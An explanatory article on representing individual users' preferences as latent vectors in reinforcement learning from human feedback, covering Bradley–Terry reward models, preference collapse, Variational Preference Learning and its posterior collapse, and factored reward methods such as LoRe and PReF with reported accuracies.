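# Representing what a person wants as a latent vector that steers an AI model

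## One shared reward or one vector per person

A preference vector is a short list of numbers that represents one person's preferences. Researchers use such vectors to personalize language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A program computes the vector from the person's choices between pairs of answers or their survey replies, and the vector then influences how the model answers that person. Researchers developed this approach because chatbot developers usually fit a single scoring rule to many people's judgments, which works well where people agree and poorly where they want different things.

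### How a model learns from comparisons

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers commonly train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

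The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs of a better and a worse answer. They used these pairs, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number meant to match how much people like the answer. In the last stage, the language model, which researchers call the policy, wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

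*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Its running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. The data show which answer the person preferred but not why. The person may have cared about the correct name, the caution or the fuller reply.

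Companies still collect such judgments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. Comparisons matter less where a program can check the outcome, as in much coding and mathematics. Developers often skip preference tuning for that kind of training, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning. That leaves human comparisons largely for taste, tone and values, which is also where people differ most.

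### From choices to scores

A reward model returns scores, but people supply only choices. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the two. For a prompt x and two answers A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 in favor of A gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The gap between two scores then equals the logarithm of the odds that a person picks the first answer over the second. Adding ten points to every score leaves the gaps, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged, so comparisons cannot show whether someone liked both answers or neither.

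Now suppose that 60% of people prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer concise ones. A shared reward model gives the same scores for everyone, so it can fit only one gap between the two answers' scores, and the best fit is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favor of detail. A policy that only maximizes the score will always write the detailed answer, even for the 40% who prefer concise ones. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a general theorem that, without a restraint, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer.

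In practice developers do add a restraint, a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. It helps less than one might expect. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what the best policy does when a share p of people prefers one of two answers:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

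Here π(y) is the probability that the trained policy gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Typical values of β lie between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the population's preference shares to a power between 10 and 100. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, a 60/40 split at β = 0.1 becomes about 98/2, and an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%. The policy would reproduce the original shares only at β = 1. If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, the trained policy does too, whatever the reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this extreme case preference collapse.

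Restoring the 60/40 split would not solve the problem either. A policy that wrote detailed answers at random 60% of the time would give people the kind of answer they wanted only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Giving everyone detailed answers would raise that to 60%. Going higher requires information about who is asking.

When people's choices are split, there may or may not be individual differences to learn. Perhaps 60 people in 100 always want detail and 40 never do, or perhaps all 100 are nearly indifferent and each picks detail six times in ten. Once developers pool the choices and drop the names, both cases can produce identical data. The Bradley–Terry model, as usually applied, fits the second explanation, in which everybody shares one taste and choices are noisy. If that explanation is true, a shared model loses nothing, and leaning towards the majority may even correct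 mistakes. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the comparison data they trained on, and that much of this disagreement may be random. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is consistent with either explanation. Distinguishing the two takes repeated choices by the same person, which a preference vector also requires.

### Pooled comparisons as an election

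Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when there are more than two possible answers, a shared reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks them by a voting rule called Borda count, rather than by simple majority. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

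Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short version of the proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best-fitting scores, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer must equal that answer's average win rate in the data; otherwise a small change to its score would improve the fit. The predicted win rate always rises with the score, so the answer with the higher win rate must also have the higher score. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer, and real training only approximates both.

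If the earlier example also includes a medium-length answer, 60% of people might rank the answers detailed, medium, concise, while the other 40% rank them medium, concise, detailed. The detailed answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. The medium answer beats the detailed one 40% of the time and the concise one always, so its Borda count is 0.7. The shared reward model therefore scores the medium answer highest, although most people prefer the detailed one. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects first replace each set of votes with the majority's choice. This preprocessing changes the voting rule, so the detailed answer would win instead.

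Borda count favors answers that few people strongly reject. That can be a sensible compromise, though critics have long complained that it rewards bland answers. A more serious problem is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a company makes a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. It asks its customers, most of them from high-income families, whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most would rather see something else, so the chatbot is trained to leave the grant out. This is a slight improvement for the majority, but it may remove the advice poorer students most needed, and the data doesn't identify those students as a separate group.

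In an invented example, reading about the grant leaves 80% of the students 1 point worse off and the other 20% 10 points better off. Including the information therefore gains an average of 1.2 points per student. Yet the answer without it wins 80% of the comparisons, and a shared reward model scores it higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, because a comparison counts the same whether the person cares a little or a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, even from unlimited samples. The reward model's ranking does match the ranking by average benefit when hidden context acts like the same random noise on every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system that followed the strongest preferences would give influence to the most extreme users, so average benefit is not obviously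 the right goal.

They found a similar effect in a real dataset, where the hidden context was the labeling instruction. Some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, and the pooled data did not separate the two. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one on about 4% of these prompts, compared with 25% for one trained on the pooled labels. Their proposed fix gives each answer a range of scores instead of one, which shows where judgments conflict but not which score belongs to which person.

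### Adding the person to the reward

Ouyang and colleagues had already suggested in 2022 that developers might train models "conditioned on the preferences of certain groups". A preference vector takes this down to the individual. The shared score r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y, becomes r(x, y, z), where z is the person's preference vector, and the Bradley–Terry formula stays the same:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x, z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A,z) - r(x,B,z))}}$$

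In the simplest case, z is a single number, +1 for someone who likes detail and −1 for someone who likes brevity, and the reward adds 2z points to any detailed answer. The formula then predicts that the first person picks the detailed answer 88% of the time and the second 12%. One reward model can therefore fit both people without treating either person's choices as noise. In practice, z has more entries, and their meanings come from training.

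In Variational Preference Learning, a person compares some pairs of answers, and an encoder, a network that takes in those choices, turns them into z. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, using the same conflict between detailed and concise answers. Other methods fit z directly, as the weights for combining basis reward functions, a small set of scoring functions that all users share. With either approach, the reward model can score answers for that particular person. Developers can then train a policy that receives z along with the prompt, training it on many different vectors so that it learns to write what each one rewards. When a new user arrives, the encoder computes a vector from a few choices, without any retraining. Compared with ordinary RLHF, Variational Preference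 Learning only needs the data to also record which comparisons came from the same person.

The main alternative to a vector is a text profile, a written description of the user that developers place in the model's prompt. In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write such a summary and give it to the reward model in place of z. They argue that compressing rich text into a vector can lose information, and that people can review and edit a summary more easily than a vector.

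### When a vector is faithful

A program can compute a vector from anyone's choices, even if the vector doesn't capture what that person likes. Here, a preference vector is *faithful* if it predicts the person's unseen choices better than both a shared reward model and another person's vector do. Unseen choices are those the researchers used neither for training nor for computing the vector. A model's held-out accuracy is the share of unseen choices it predicts correctly.

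The test follows *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026). It predicts each person's held-out choices using a scoring rule fitted to that person, one fitted to the whole population, and one fitted to a randomly chosen other user. In the 60/40 example, if everyone's taste is firm, a person's own vector could reach 100% accuracy, while the shared model gets 60% and a random stranger's vector averages 52%. A personal vector that scored 56% would therefore beat the stranger's but do worse than the shared model, which uses no personal vector.

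A personalized model may beat an older shared one only because its training data suited the task better. Replacing the person's vector with a stranger's tests for this. If the training data explains the whole improvement, the stranger's vector would work as well as the person's own.

Eldagla and colleagues checked that the test can detect personal taste when it exists by simulating 60 users with known, conflicting preferences. In one run, a user's own scoring rule predicted 91% of held-out choices, compared with 52% for the population's rule, and it beat another user's rule by 33 percentage points. Real people are harder to test because their choices are noisy and no one knows their true preferences in advance.

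Faithfulness in this sense concerns only prediction. A policy might produce the same answer for everyone even when given faithful vectors, and an unfaithful vector might greatly change the answers in ways the person didn't want.

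## Inferring the vector from a person's choices

Variational Preference Learning (VPL) is based on the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a small, partly random code and then reconstructs the data from it. VPL compresses some of a person's choices into a code and uses that code to predict their other choices.

### From choices to a vector

Suppose a person has compared eight pairs of answers. A pretrained language model reads each answer together with its prompt, and the program keeps the list of numbers that the model computes at the end of the text. This list, called an embedding, represents the text in later steps. For each pair, a small network combines the two embeddings and a record of which answer the person chose into a summary of that choice.

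A self-attention layer then merges the eight summaries. It gives each summary a weight that depends on the others, so a revealing choice can count for more than one almost anybody would make. The layer accepts sets of different sizes, and Poddar and colleagues gave it between two and eight choices in their hardest language test.

For each entry of the vector z, the encoder returns a mean μ and a variance σ², which describe a bell curve of plausible values. The program then draws each entry from its curve. A large variance means that the person's choices left that entry uncertain. The vector had 512 entries with GPT-2 and 1,024 with the larger model Llama-2-7B, so it is short only compared with the text of eight prompts and sixteen answers.

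To score a new answer, the program attaches z to its embedding, and another small network turns the combined list into the score r(x, y, z). The Bradley–Terry formula then converts the scores of two answers into the probability that this person prefers the first.

During training, the encoder sees some of a person's choices, and the reward model has to predict a different choice by the same person. On larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues found it essential to repeat each prediction four or eight times, each time with a different sample of the person's other choices.

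### The training objective

Ideally, training would maximize the probability of people's choices averaged over every possible vector, but that average is too expensive to compute. VPL maximizes this expression instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D)}\big[\ln P(A \succ B \mid x, z)\big] \;-\; w\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

D is the set of choices the encoder sees, q(z | D) is the set of bell curves it returns, and A is the answer the person chose in the new pair. Training averages the expression over many people and pairs.

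The first term rewards accurate predictions. If the reward model gives the person's actual choice a probability of 50%, the term is ln 0.5 = −0.69, and at 88% it rises to −0.13. The encoder can raise this term only by producing vectors that help the reward model predict the person's choices.

The second term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D_KL, which measures how far the person's bell curves lie from a fixed reference p(z) that normally has mean 0 and variance 1 in every entry. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorizing each person with a precise, unique code. It also keeps the vectors in a known region, which is useful because Poddar and colleagues train the policy on vectors drawn from p(z).

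The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. At w = 1, the expression is a lower bound on the log probability that training would ideally maximize. Researchers often use far smaller weights for language models. Poddar and colleagues used 0.0001 in one of their language tests and 0 in the other, which removed the penalty.

### Tests on simulated users

The first test used a dataset called Pets, for which GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. Both simulated types of user like birds best and rabbits least, but one type prefers dogs to cats and the other the reverse. The encoder saw between one and four of a user's choices between dogs and cats. With GPT-2 as the base model, VPL predicted every held-out choice correctly. A shared reward model got only 63.3% of the choices between dogs and cats right, though it got 94.9% right overall because the types agree on the other five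 of the six possible pairings. This test is easy for an encoder, since a single choice between a dog and a cat reveals the user's type.

UltraFeedback-P is harder. It builds on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 scored separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user cares about only one of these qualities and always chooses the answer with the higher score for it. One version has two types of user, who care about helpfulness or honesty. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which these two agreed or had no preference, which left about 4,000. The other version has a type for each of the four qualities. For this version, they removed the pairs on which all four types agreed, along with each user's ties, which left about 7,500 pairs per type.

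With GPT-2, VPL raised accuracy on two types from the shared reward model's 49.8% to 74.8%, and on four types from 53.5% to 61.5%. The gain on two types was similar with Llama-2-7B, from 47.2% to 76.4%.

The filtering limits the shared model to about 50% accuracy with two user types. Helpfulness users and honesty users make opposite choices on every remaining pair, so any shared prediction is right for one type and wrong for the other. The 25-point gain shows that VPL can tell two opposed types apart when every choice depends on the user's type, but not how much a vector would help with ordinary data, where people agree about many answers.

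Poddar and colleagues also trained both models on the honesty users only, which left nothing to personalize. Both reached about 77%, which suggests that the remaining errors came from the difficulty of predicting GPT-4's scores from the text. VPL's 75% on two types is close to this level, although the pairs were not the same. Its 61.5% on four types is much lower. One likely reason is that a choice in the four-type data often fits two or three types, so a few choices may not identify the user.

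*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reports 61.6% accuracy on the same four-type data with a simpler model that fits a few weights for each person. The two tests sampled each person's choices slightly differently, but the matching results suggest that VPL's bell curves and sampling added little accuracy.

A further experiment shows that VPL's improvement came from the vector. At test time, Poddar and colleagues reversed some of the choices they gave to the encoder. VPL still beat the shared reward model when they reversed 25% of the choices. When they reversed 50%, the choices carried no information about the user, and VPL's accuracy fell to the shared model's level.

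VPL also did well with simulated robots. In a maze where users wanted the robot to reach different places, a policy trained on a shared reward went to the wrong place, while VPL's policy did about as well as one that knew the goal. Picking the most informative questions halved the number that users had to answer. The scores for some vectors covered a far wider range than those for others, which made it hard to train one policy for everyone. Poddar and colleagues solved this by computing a Borda count for each user instead of for a population. They replaced each raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer that outcome to a sample of others.

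### Posterior collapse

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL's encoder can stop putting any information into the vector, which in effect leaves one reward model shared by everyone. Researchers had already seen this failure in other variational autoencoders. They call it posterior collapse because q(z | D) is called the posterior in statistics.

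The KL penalty shows what the collapsed state looks like. For a vector with d entries and the usual reference, the penalty is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \ln \sigma_j^2 - 1\right)$$

An entry contributes nothing when its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, and a positive amount otherwise. The total is therefore zero only if the encoder returns the reference curves. If it does so for everyone, z is random noise unrelated to the person's choices. Encoding any information about a person raises the divergence above zero. An entry with mean 2 and variance 0.25, for example, adds 2.3.

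That penalty alone cannot explain the failures Kim and Kim observed. In their main experiments, the weight w was at most 0.00003. Even if each of a vector's 1,024 entries had a penalty of 2.3 before weighting, the weighted total would be about 0.07, and a few entries would be enough to distinguish four types. When two equally common types disagree about a pair, knowing the user's type can improve the first term by as much as 0.69. An informative vector would therefore still give a better result, but training does not reach it.

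Kim and Kim's explanation is that the reward model can predict many choices without the vector, because it receives the full embedding of the prompt and answer. Early in training, the encoder has not yet learned to summarize choices, so z is mostly noise, and the reward model can improve faster by relying on the text and giving z little weight. Once z no longer affects the predictions, the first term stops training the encoder to make z informative. Only the penalty then influences the encoder, and even a tiny penalty gradually pulls the means to 0 and the variances to 1. Kim and Kim observed that the means and variances carried some signal at first and then drifted to those values.

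They measured collapse by counting active dimensions, the entries of the vector whose mean varies noticeably from one user to another. With four user types, VPL had no active dimensions at any of the three penalty weights they tried, with either of two Llama 3 models. Its accuracy was about 57%, the same as the shared reward model's. They also replaced the user's vector with random noise, which hardly changed a collapsed model's predictions.

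The results on two types were less regular. VPL had no active dimensions at the weakest penalty, but about 90% of its dimensions were active at a penalty ten times stronger. This is further evidence that the size of the penalty is not the main cause. Accuracy always stayed close to the shared model's 62%, even when many dimensions were active. A vector can therefore vary from user to user without helping to predict their choices, so counting active dimensions can detect collapse but cannot show that a vector is faithful.

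Some reports of posterior collapse describe a different problem. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) use the term for runs in which the encoder returned invalid numbers and training broke down. In their tests, VPL was less accurate than a shared reward model on five of six simulated control tasks, such as driving and kitchen work, and 0.4 points more accurate on the sixth. Although they were proposing a rival method, they report tuning VPL extensively, so its success with robots may depend heavily on the task and the settings.

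### Reversing every choice

To find a sign that an encoder is working, Kim and Kim swapped the chosen and rejected answers in all of a user's pairs, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite taste. They compared the encoder's output for the two users on the Pets data. A collapsed model gave the same output for both, while in a working model the mean changed sign and the variances stayed almost the same. This makes sense because reversing the choices changes what a person likes but not how much evidence the choices provide.

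Their method, Swap-guided Preference Learning, trains the encoder to behave this way. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The first part is therefore 1 if the mean's direction does not change and 0 if it reverses completely. The symbol ℓ stands for the list of the variances' logarithms. The second part penalizes changes in the variances, and Kim and Kim gave it a small weight, η = 0.1.

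Kim and Kim also pass the sampled vector through a flow, a series of steps that shift and rescale each entry depending on the entries before it. They do this because a bell curve has a single peak, which may be too simple a shape for a population with several distinct tastes. Two steps worked best. The encoder supplies extra information to guide the steps, and the program splits this information into two parts. The part that changes sign when the choices are reversed controls the shifts, and the part that stays the same controls the rescaling. The reward model then uses the vector to adjust every entry of the answer's embedding, whereas VPL only attaches it to the end.

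On four types, accuracy rose from about 57% to 61.6% with the smaller Llama model and 62.2% with the larger one. On two types, the gain was only about one point. Most of the vector's dimensions were active at every penalty weight, and training took less than 2% longer.

| Test | User types | Shared reward model | VPL | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, GPT-2 | 2 | 49.8% | 74.8% | – |
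| Poddar and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 2 | 47.2% | 76.4% | – |
| Poddar and colleagues, GPT-2 | 4 | 53.5% | 61.5% | – |
| Kim and Kim, Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Kim and Kim, Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Kim and Kim, Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Kim and Kim, Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

The sign-reversal penalty contributed to this gain only in combination with the flow. With the larger model on four types, adding only the penalty to VPL left accuracy at 57.2% with no active dimensions. Adding only the flow gave 59.1%, and adding both gave 62.1%. With the smaller model, removing the penalty from the complete method lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%.

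The method also needs enough choices. The main experiments gave the encoder up to eight pairs per user. With only two to four, accuracy was 58.1%, about one point above the shared reward model's. Mistaken choices had less effect. When Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the choices in the four-type data, accuracy barely changed, at 61.4%.

### Why the shared baselines differ

With two types of people, Kim and Kim's shared reward model scored 62%, while the one in the original VPL tests scored about 50%. A better base model cannot explain the difference, because no shared model can beat 50% when two equally represented types disagree on every pair, and Llama-2-7B did no better than GPT-2 in the original tests.

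The more likely explanation is that Kim and Kim kept pairs on which the types agree, although they do not say so. A shared model can do better than chance on pairs where everyone prefers the same answer. In the original filtering, which *CoPL* (2025) also describes, the two-type version drops every pair that both types label alike, while the four-type version drops only the pairs on which all four agree. Poddar and colleagues therefore ended up with about 4,000 pairs per type in one version and 7,500 in the other. Kim and Kim's training data contain exactly 27,818 samples per type in both versions, which is unlikely if they applied the same filters.

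Keeping those pairs would also explain why the improved method gained so little on two types, because a vector cannot improve predictions where everyone agrees. If the types disagreed on a fifth of the pairs, for instance, raising accuracy on that fifth from 50% to 75% would add only five points overall. Including pairs that everyone agrees on also makes collapse more likely, because the text alone predicts many of the choices and some of the eight pairs the encoder sees reveal nothing about the user.

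Kim and Kim used different data and never tried a penalty weight of zero, the setting behind VPL's original UltraFeedback-P results, so their results do not refute the original 75%. Their results do show that VPL can fail when agreement and disagreement are mixed, as they are in real people's choices.

### Storing a vector for each user

Developers can also learn the vectors without an encoder. According to Poddar and colleagues, P-RLHF (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) learns a fixed representation for each user and gives it to the reward model. In the simplest form of this approach, the program keeps a table with one row of numbers per user. Whenever the model mispredicts one of Anna's choices during training, the training algorithm adjusts both her row and the reward model.

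Someone who joins after training has no row. The developers could start them with an average row, but every newcomer would get the same one, so it would not be personalized. To personalize it, they have to collect some of the person's choices, hold the reward model fixed and run the training algorithm on the new row. They have to repeat this for every newcomer and whenever they want to include new choices. An encoder avoids the extra fitting because it has learned a general rule for turning choices into vectors.

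A general rule may suit some people poorly, while a person's own row can fit their choices closely if there are enough of them. *VISTA* (2026), which applies a VPL-style encoder to survey answers and uses the sign-reversal penalty, combines the two. It starts from the encoder's estimate and then adjusts each person's mean in 100 further steps.

An encoder also needs training data from people with similar tastes. Kalra and colleagues trained VPL on three simulated users who each wanted a robot arm to reach a different target, then tested it on a fourth user with a new target. Depending on which user they left out, VPL predicted 36%, 33%, 0% or 100% of the new user's choices correctly, for an average of 42%, which is worse than guessing.

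## Building each person's reward from shared parts

VPL's reward model can combine a preference vector with the text of an answer in whatever way training finds useful. A simpler design uses the vector only to set how much each of a few shared scoring functions counts for a person:

$$r_u(x, y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, \phi_k(x, y)$$

Each φ_k is a basis reward function, and the preference vector w_u holds person u's weight for each one. Researchers call this a factored reward.

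### Two people and two functions

Suppose one function scores brevity and the other warmth. Answer A is brief and neutral in tone, with scores (2, 0), and answer B is longer and warmer, with scores (0, 1). For a person with weights (0.8, 0.2), A is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and B is worth 0.2. The gap is 1.4, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that this person picks A with probability 0.80. A second person has weights (−0.5, 1), so they dislike brevity and like warmth. For them, A is worth −1 and B is worth 1, which lowers the probability of picking A to 0.12.

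Real systems learn the functions in training, and nobody specifies in advance that they should measure brevity or warmth. After training, the program only has to find the weights for each new person. It uses the functions to calculate how the two answers in each comparison differ, here by (2, −1), and looks for the weights that make the person's choices most probable. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method with a single best solution that a computer can find reliably. Choosing A over B suggests only that twice the person's brevity weight exceeds their warmth weight, so the program needs several different comparisons to estimate each weight.

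### From recommendations to rewards

The idea comes from collaborative filtering, which shops and streaming services use to recommend products. A table of ratings with 1,000 users as rows and 10,000 films as columns has ten million cells, very few of them filled in. If tastes vary in only five main ways, five numbers per user and five per film, 55,000 in total, can approximate the whole table. A few ratings can then be enough to estimate a new user's five numbers.

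*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts a version of this method that uses comparisons instead of ratings. A chatbot's "items" are all possible pairs of a prompt and an answer, far too many for a table, so *LoRe* replaces the columns with a network that computes the basis functions' scores for any text.

*CoPL* is closer to recommendation software. It links users to the answers they chose or rejected and passes information along those links, so two people can influence each other's vectors even if they never judged the same pair. A new user's vector is a weighted average of existing users' vectors, with more weight on users whose predicted tastes match the new user's choices.

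These methods all assume that people differ in a limited number of ways. If someone cares about a quality that no basis function measures, more answers from that person will not help. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) loosens this assumption by looking for shared structure in the parameters of everyone's reward models, rather than requiring everyone to share the same features.

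### LoRe: weights that cannot be negative

LoRe starts from an existing reward model that turns each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers. Bose and colleagues leave that model unchanged and add one layer that converts these numbers into a score for each basis function. Training adjusts the layer and all users' weights together. With ten basis functions, the layer has 40,960 shared parameters, and each person has ten weights. Bose and colleagues reported better accuracy than VPL, but they told Eldagla and colleagues that a preprocessing error in their own code had affected the figures.

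LoRe requires each person's weights to be zero or more and to sum to one. The weights on brevity and warmth must therefore be (a, 1 − a) for some a between 0 and 1. The gap between A and B is then 3a − 1, which lies between −1 and 2, so the probability of choosing A can only be between 0.27 and 0.88, which excludes the second person's 0.12.

Stretching the scores would widen this range, but the model still could not predict that anyone prefers the longer of two equally warm answers. For example, if a brief answer scores (2, 1) and a longer one scores (0, 1), the second person picks the longer one with probability 0.73. But under LoRe's constraint, the brief answer's reward exceeds the longer one's by 2a, which is never negative.

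Adding an opposite function fixes this. If a third function scores length as minus brevity, A becomes (2, 0, −2) and B becomes (0, 1, 0). Weights of (0, 2/3, 1/3) satisfy the constraint and make B's score 4/3 higher than A's, which gives A a probability of 0.21. Multiplying all three functions by 1.5 raises the gap to 2 and lowers that probability to 0.12. For any number of functions, one extra is enough if it opposes the sum of all the others and the scores are large enough. LoRe can therefore represent people with opposite tastes, but it has to learn an additional function.

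Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this on their simulated users with conflicting preferences. With one basis function, LoRe's held-out accuracy was 51%, about chance, because its weights must sum to one and so a single weight is 1 for every user. A model with one function whose weight could be positive or negative reached 89%, and LoRe needed two functions to match it.

The constraint is convenient when the weights also serve as mixing proportions. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) infers such weights, and how uncertain they are, from a person's choices. It then uses the weights to blend several models, each tuned for a different reward.

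### PReF: a better starting point for training

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) allow weights to be positive or negative. Their method, PReF, also addresses a difficulty in learning the functions and weights together. The reward depends on their product, so training can settle on a poor combination, and the result depends heavily on the random starting values. Different combinations can also produce identical rewards, which matters when interpreting the vector.

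PReF begins with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. A cell contains 1 if the user chose the first answer and 0 if they chose the second. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, finds the few patterns whose weighted sums best reproduce the table. One pattern might separate the pairs where users who prefer short answers choose the first answer from those where they choose the second. The decomposition gives each user initial weights and each pair initial scores.

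These scores cover only the pairs in the table, so PReF trains a network to predict them from the text. It then adjusts the network and the weights together by maximum likelihood estimation, making the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, with a penalty on large weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues left out either the decomposition or the penalty, results varied more between training runs. For new users, leaving out the decomposition hurt results the most.

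The table is useful only if many people judge the same pairs, which is rare in existing datasets. In PRISM, each participant rated answers from their own conversations. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o play the participants, using their survey profiles, and collected about 110,000 simulated choices, with 50 users judging each pair. In their other dataset, Attributes, GPT-4o plays 84 users who each have two traits, such as liking concise answers and liking formal ones. They tested PReF with real people only in a small study, which a later section covers.

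### Choosing the next question

A newcomer will not answer hundreds of questions, so PReF chooses each one to reduce its uncertainty about the person's weights. The first question is random. After every answer, the program refits the weights and looks for the pair whose predicted score gap could change most, given what it still does not know. If d is the difference between two answers' basis scores, the uncertainty about that pair is proportional to

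$$U(d) = \sqrt{d^{\top} H^{-1} d}, \qquad H = \beta I + \sum_{s} p_s (1 - p_s)\, d_s d_s^{\top}$$

The sum covers the questions the person has already answered. Here d_s is the difference between the two answers in question s, and p_s is the current model's probability that the person picks the first answer. The matrix H records how much evidence the program has about each direction of taste. The term βI, where I is the identity matrix, comes from the penalty on large weights and gives every direction a small starting amount of evidence.

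For example, suppose someone has compared four pairs of answers that differ only in brevity, by 2 points, and chose the briefer answer twice. The estimated brevity weight is then 0 and each p_s is 0.5, so each pair adds 0.25 × 2² = 1 to the evidence on brevity. Starting from β = 1, the evidence is now 5 for brevity and still 1 for warmth. The uncertainty is 2/√5 = 0.89 for another pair that differs by 2 points in brevity and 2 for a pair that differs by 2 points in warmth, so the program asks about warmth next.

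The factor p_s(1 − p_s) is largest when the model assigns both choices equal probability. A question whose answer the model predicts with 98% confidence adds only about 0.02 times the squared difference, compared with 0.25 times when both choices are equally likely. PReF can also have a language model write two new answers that differ in the most uncertain direction, instead of searching a fixed list.

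Shenfeld and colleagues say that 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a person's weights. PReF has only six or eight weights to estimate. In their tests, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. On Attributes, PReF's answers beat the starting model's 77% of the time after five questions, 83% after ten, and only 85% after twenty. A separate reward model for each user needed over 500 comparisons to reach full performance.

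In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, André Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as its length or its share of adverbs. Their model correctly predicted 59% of a new user's choices after the user answered five randomly chosen questions, 71% after ten, 77% after thirty and 79% after ninety. The simulated users had simple tastes, and people with more complicated ones may need to answer more questions.

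*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) uses the same kind of weighted reward but lets the person pick the best of several options instead of choosing between two.

### Starting from the average person

When a person has answered very few questions, the penalty largely determines the estimate. PReF's penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and a person whose weights are all zero has no preference between any two answers. It would often be better to assume that a newcomer resembles everyone else.

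*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) applies factored rewards to image generation. It splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, and penalizes the deviation. Someone who has given no answers therefore gets the population's weights, and each answer can move that person's weights away from them. Eldagla and colleagues use the same split for language models.

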